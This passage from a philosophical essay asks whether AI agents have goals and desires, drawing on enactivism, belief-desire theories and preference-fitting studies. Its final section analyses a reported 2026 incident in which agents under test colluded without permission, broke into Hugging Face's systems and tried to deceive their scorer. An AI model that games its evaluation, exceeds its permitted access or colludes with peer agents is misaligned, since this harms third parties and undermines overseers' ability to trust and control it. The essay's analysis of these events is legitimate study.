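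None of the agents earned enough to cover its running costs. They started with a fixed balance of $600, and when it became clear that this would run out, the researchers introduced an allowance of $15 a day. The sale would have covered about eight hours at that rate. Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. First, the internet offers agents almost no way to earn money, since websites demand phone numbers and proof that the user is human. Second, the models were much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running than at solving problems that people gave them.

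The agents became less dependent on prompting. At first they almost always wrote in reply to someone, but later they sent most of their messages when nobody had written to them in the previous 15 minutes. In between, however, the researchers deleted a standard instruction not to pursue self-preservation and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of these changes from anything that emerged by itself, and they do not claim to have created artificial life.

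The third premise therefore holds in this test, since people kept the agents running. It might not hold for an agent that made money. An enactivist could reply that the money would only pay other people to maintain the computers, but someone in a city also buys food that other people grow. The ability to restart a stopped agent doesn't settle the question either, because tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, can dry out, stop nearly all their metabolism and revive when wet.

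The more important difference arises while the agent is running. A tardigrade's body is always breaking down and its activity repairs it, whereas an agent's files stay the same unless something changes them. This difference matters even to the version of the argument based on habits. A pianist who stops practising loses her skill, but if sami stopped writing about itself, the old description would still be there in the next session. Engineers could make the files decay unless the agent kept renewing them, which would bring it closer to meeting the enactive conditions. But it is hard to believe that adding a program that deletes files would be enough to give sami something at stake.

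### Beliefs and desires in a text file

Other philosophers begin with theories of belief and desire instead of theories of life. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, places the enactivists at one end of a range of views about AI agency and those who judge agency by behaviour at the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that language agents have beliefs and desires on most of the leading theories, including some that don't rely on behaviour alone.

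Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident was a program that recorded its observations in a text file and used a language model to draw conclusions from them and then plan its day. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited others, asked what they would like to do there, and worked their answers into its plans. The table shows what different theories would require for this resident to want the party, and how it fares on each.

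| Theory | What wanting the party requires | Does the agent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Desires as dispositions to act | Tending to do what would bring the party about if its beliefs were true | Yes |
| Dennett's interpretation | Behaviour that an observer predicts well by assuming the desire | Yes |
| Fodor's representations | An inner state with this content that causes suitable behaviour | Yes |
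| Dispositions that include experiences | Tending to have certain conscious experiences as well | At best a borderline case, unless it is conscious |
| Desires as tendencies to feel pleasure | Tending to feel pleasure when the party seems to be happening | Not unless it is conscious |
| Roles taken from the science of the human mind | A state that works as desires do in people | Perhaps not |

The result for Fodor's theory may be the most surprising, since that theory requires the most specific inner structure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that the agent's memory contains sentences that can be true or false and that affect what it does, so its language of thought is English. But a sentence in a notebook gets its meaning from people who can read it, and Fodor was looking for inner states that mean something without a reader. The agent may meet his requirement if the language model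 that processes its memory understands the sentences there; otherwise they depend on human readers for their meaning, as the notebook's do. The answer therefore depends on how the dispute about grounding is resolved.

The party began as an objective that the researchers wrote into the agent's file. That origin alone doesn't rule it out as a desire, since people don't choose to feel hunger, and many get their ambitions from their parents.

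Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also challenge the second enactive premise. On one popular theory of wellbeing, a creature's life goes well to the extent that its desires are satisfied. If the agent wants the party, a successful party is then good for it, even though it has no metabolism to maintain. Enactivists hold that things matter to a creature because it needs to maintain itself, and that its goals follow from that, whereas on the desire theory things matter to a creature because it wants them.

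The desire theory has trouble with compulsions. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good in doing so. Turning on another radio does not seem to improve his life, so Chris Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction counts, not a mere disposition to act. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action when it reaches the action by reasoning towards its basic goals. If its basic goal is to organise a party, that would explain its attraction to sending invitations, but not to the party itself. If a sentence in a file merely disposes the agent to organise parties, it could relate to parties as the man relates to radios.

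### Whether agency is an empirical matter

In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) treats intentional agency, or acting on beliefs and desires, as one of three conditions for free will, along with having alternatives and control over one's actions. For List, a desire represents a state of affairs to be achieved, or ranks several of them. He and Dietrich had earlier defended the reality of preferences in economics, and he argues similarly about machines that if the best explanation of a system's behaviour involves ascribing goals to it, that is evidence that it has them.

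Unlike Dennett, List treats success in predicting a system as only a fallible sign that it has beliefs and desires. He also answers the objection that a language model is only an algorithm, arguing that a human being is likewise a physical system. Neuroscientists can describe a person without mentioning wants, but nobody could explain an election that way.

List agrees with Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that it is "largely an empirical matter" whether AI systems have beliefs. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions, and internal states that track the truth may help it make them. But training may not produce such states, so researchers have to look for them. List cites a 2023 study in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found internal activity in language models that reliably encoded where places are and when events happened.

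List's condition of control suggests another test. A mental state controls an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it if the circumstances had been slightly different. Someone could delete the party from the Smallville agent's file and see whether the invitations stop, then restore it, change the weather, and see whether the agent still invites people. This would be good evidence about what produces the behaviour. Enactivists could accept any result and still ask whether a cancelled party would matter to the agent.

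### Belief-desire-intention software

Programmers were writing beliefs and desires into software well before language models existed. In belief-desire-intention software, which they developed largely from Bratman's theory of plans, separate data structures store what the program takes to be true, what it could aim at, and what it has settled on doing. A program that controls a hospital delivery robot might work like this:

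1. It updates its beliefs: the battery is at 30% and the east corridor is blocked.
2. It considers its desires: to deliver a parcel to room 12 and to keep the battery above 20%.
3. It chooses a goal that it can achieve according to its beliefs, and this becomes its intention.
4. It follows a plan for the goal until it succeeds or its beliefs make the intention unreasonable.

Viale and Gallagher object to giving therapy chatbots goals of the belief-desire-intention kind, because such a program tends to commit too firmly to one goal and may push a patient towards a story about herself that a designer chose in advance. They contrast this with ELIZA, a 1960s program that answered people by turning whatever they typed into a question. ELIZA had no goal for the conversation, so any solution had to come from the patient.

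Viale and Gallagher's evidence is thin, mainly anecdotes about people who liked talking to ELIZA. The rigidity is a fault by Bratman's standards too, because he thought people should reconsider a plan when they have good reason to. Viale and Gallagher also discuss Peter Wallis's proposal for a program that would recognise where the patient is heading and join in. They acknowledge that such a program, like ELIZA, could reinforce the patient's disorder, so they still want a human therapist to guide the process.

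The software also shows the risk of arguing from labels. The robot's program has a part called "desires", but if a programmer renamed it "list 2", the robot would deliver parcels exactly as before. Nobody has written such a list for a language model, so researchers have to infer its desires from its behavior or from patterns in its internal activity.

### Utilities fitted to a model's answers

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to infer language models' preferences in much the way an observer could work out the value of a cab from a woman's choices. They described 500 outcomes, showed models two at a time, and asked which the model would prefer. They asked repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. Because a model may answer differently each time, they treated utilities as random quantities. If $\mu_x$ is the average utility of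 outcome $x$ and $\sigma_x^2$ measures how much it varies, the probability that the model chooses $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts a number into a probability using the normal curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If $x$ has an average utility of 1.5, $y$ has 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

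More capable models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of preferences among three outcomes were circular, so it would have been hard to exploit them with a money pump. In more capable models, the utilities of lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of their prizes. Among the disturbing results, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life.

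Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that models' answers to questions about values can change a good deal with how a question is asked, including its wording and whether it allows a neutral answer. Mazeika's procedure can hide one such instability. If a model always picks the first option, it will choose each outcome half the time when researchers present the options in both orders, and the formula will record it as indifferent. Forcing a choice can also make a very slight tendency look like a firm ranking of nationalities.

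People also change their answers when the wording changes, and Sen's dinner guest sensibly chose a different apple when the plate changed. Instability therefore doesn't prove that models have no preferences, but it does limit what we can infer from the fitted utilities. If each wording produces its own consistent ranking, an economist who favours the as-if reading has several utility functions and no reason to attribute one in particular to the model. Instability is a bigger problem for the portfolio model, which requires stable preferences.

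The questions were also about what GPT-4o would prefer. They didn't test what it would do, because it had no way to save anyone. Its answers might have been reports of a preference, or continuations of the text that its training made likely.

### Why goals are hard to attribute

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why such questions are harder to answer about language models than about animals. The paper accepts a version of Dennett's view of belief, in which beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so an observer who knows two of them can often work out the third. For example, if a hungry dog walks past a cupboard and scratches at the fridge, we can guess that it thinks the food is in the fridge.

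This works because we already know roughly what animals want: to eat, escape, fight and mate. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. Smith and colleagues compare saying that a model wants to reduce its training error to saying that an animal wants to maximise its genetic fitness. The claim about fitness describes the process that shaped the animal, not what the animal wants.

Models' beliefs are also hard to pin down, because a change in the prompt can alter what a model treats as true or lead it to play a character. In ordinary conversation, a model also does nothing but speak. If a man says the ice is safe but walks around the lake, we can tell from his route that he doesn't believe it. If a chatbot calls the ice safe in one conversation and dangerous in another, we have only its two statements to go on. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying agents that can act.

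The comparison with animals gives enactivists some support. We know what animals want largely because we know what they need to survive and reproduce. Even if a system without such needs can have goals, those goals will be harder for others to identify.

### Motives in a security incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks communicated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), outside evaluators tried to explain what the agents were trying to achieve. They studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and written reasoning. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

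METR concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored, so they could trick the scoring program, and were less interested in stealing answers. Many were already confident their own task was impossible. They also expected the scorer to check how they got their answers, although OpenAI had not set it up to. This mistake helps explain what they did, just as the man's mistake helps explain why he ran for a cancelled train. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their peers.

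Dennett would ask how much this explanation predicts. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems would help with a wider plan to cheat, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no sign that the systems would help. We would expect this of someone with that goal, though METR notes that the agent's run may simply have ended around then.

The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but held back because they expected the scorer to object. Researchers could check whether the agents meet List's condition of control by repeating the test in a sealed environment and convincing some agents that the scorer looks only at answers. If the belief and the goal controlled what the agents did, those agents should submit their answers and leave other people's systems alone. If they attacked anyway, their written reasoning would be poor evidence of what caused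 their behavior.

On the enactive account, the agents had no goals of their own, because failing the test would not have made any of them disintegrate and the standard of success came from outside them. This may be right, but it would not have helped Hugging Face predict the attack. The account is more relevant to whether the agents lost anything when their runs ended.

The incident most resembles Dewey's account in how the agents' aims changed. In the early hours, many worked together on genuine solutions. They then turned to deceiving the scorer, and later to Hugging Face as a source of clues. Much like Dewey's ends-in-view, each aim guided what they did until it was blocked or something more promising turned up. A defender of the portfolio model can reply that the agents wanted a passing score all along and only changed their subgoals. Dewey himself might also have hesitated to apply his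 account here, because he was describing how living creatures deal with their surroundings.

Dewey proposed measuring how much people value an end by the trouble they take over it and what they give up for it, and this measure could help to decide between these readings. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would provide information for the rest. An agent that wanted only its own passing score should have refused. But METR also found that agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little of their budget left, and told at least one that it had no score left to lose. An agent that can no longer pass gives up nothing by running such an experiment, so its help is weak evidence of a new goal. The evidence would be stronger if agents that were about to pass gave up their own scores to help the others.
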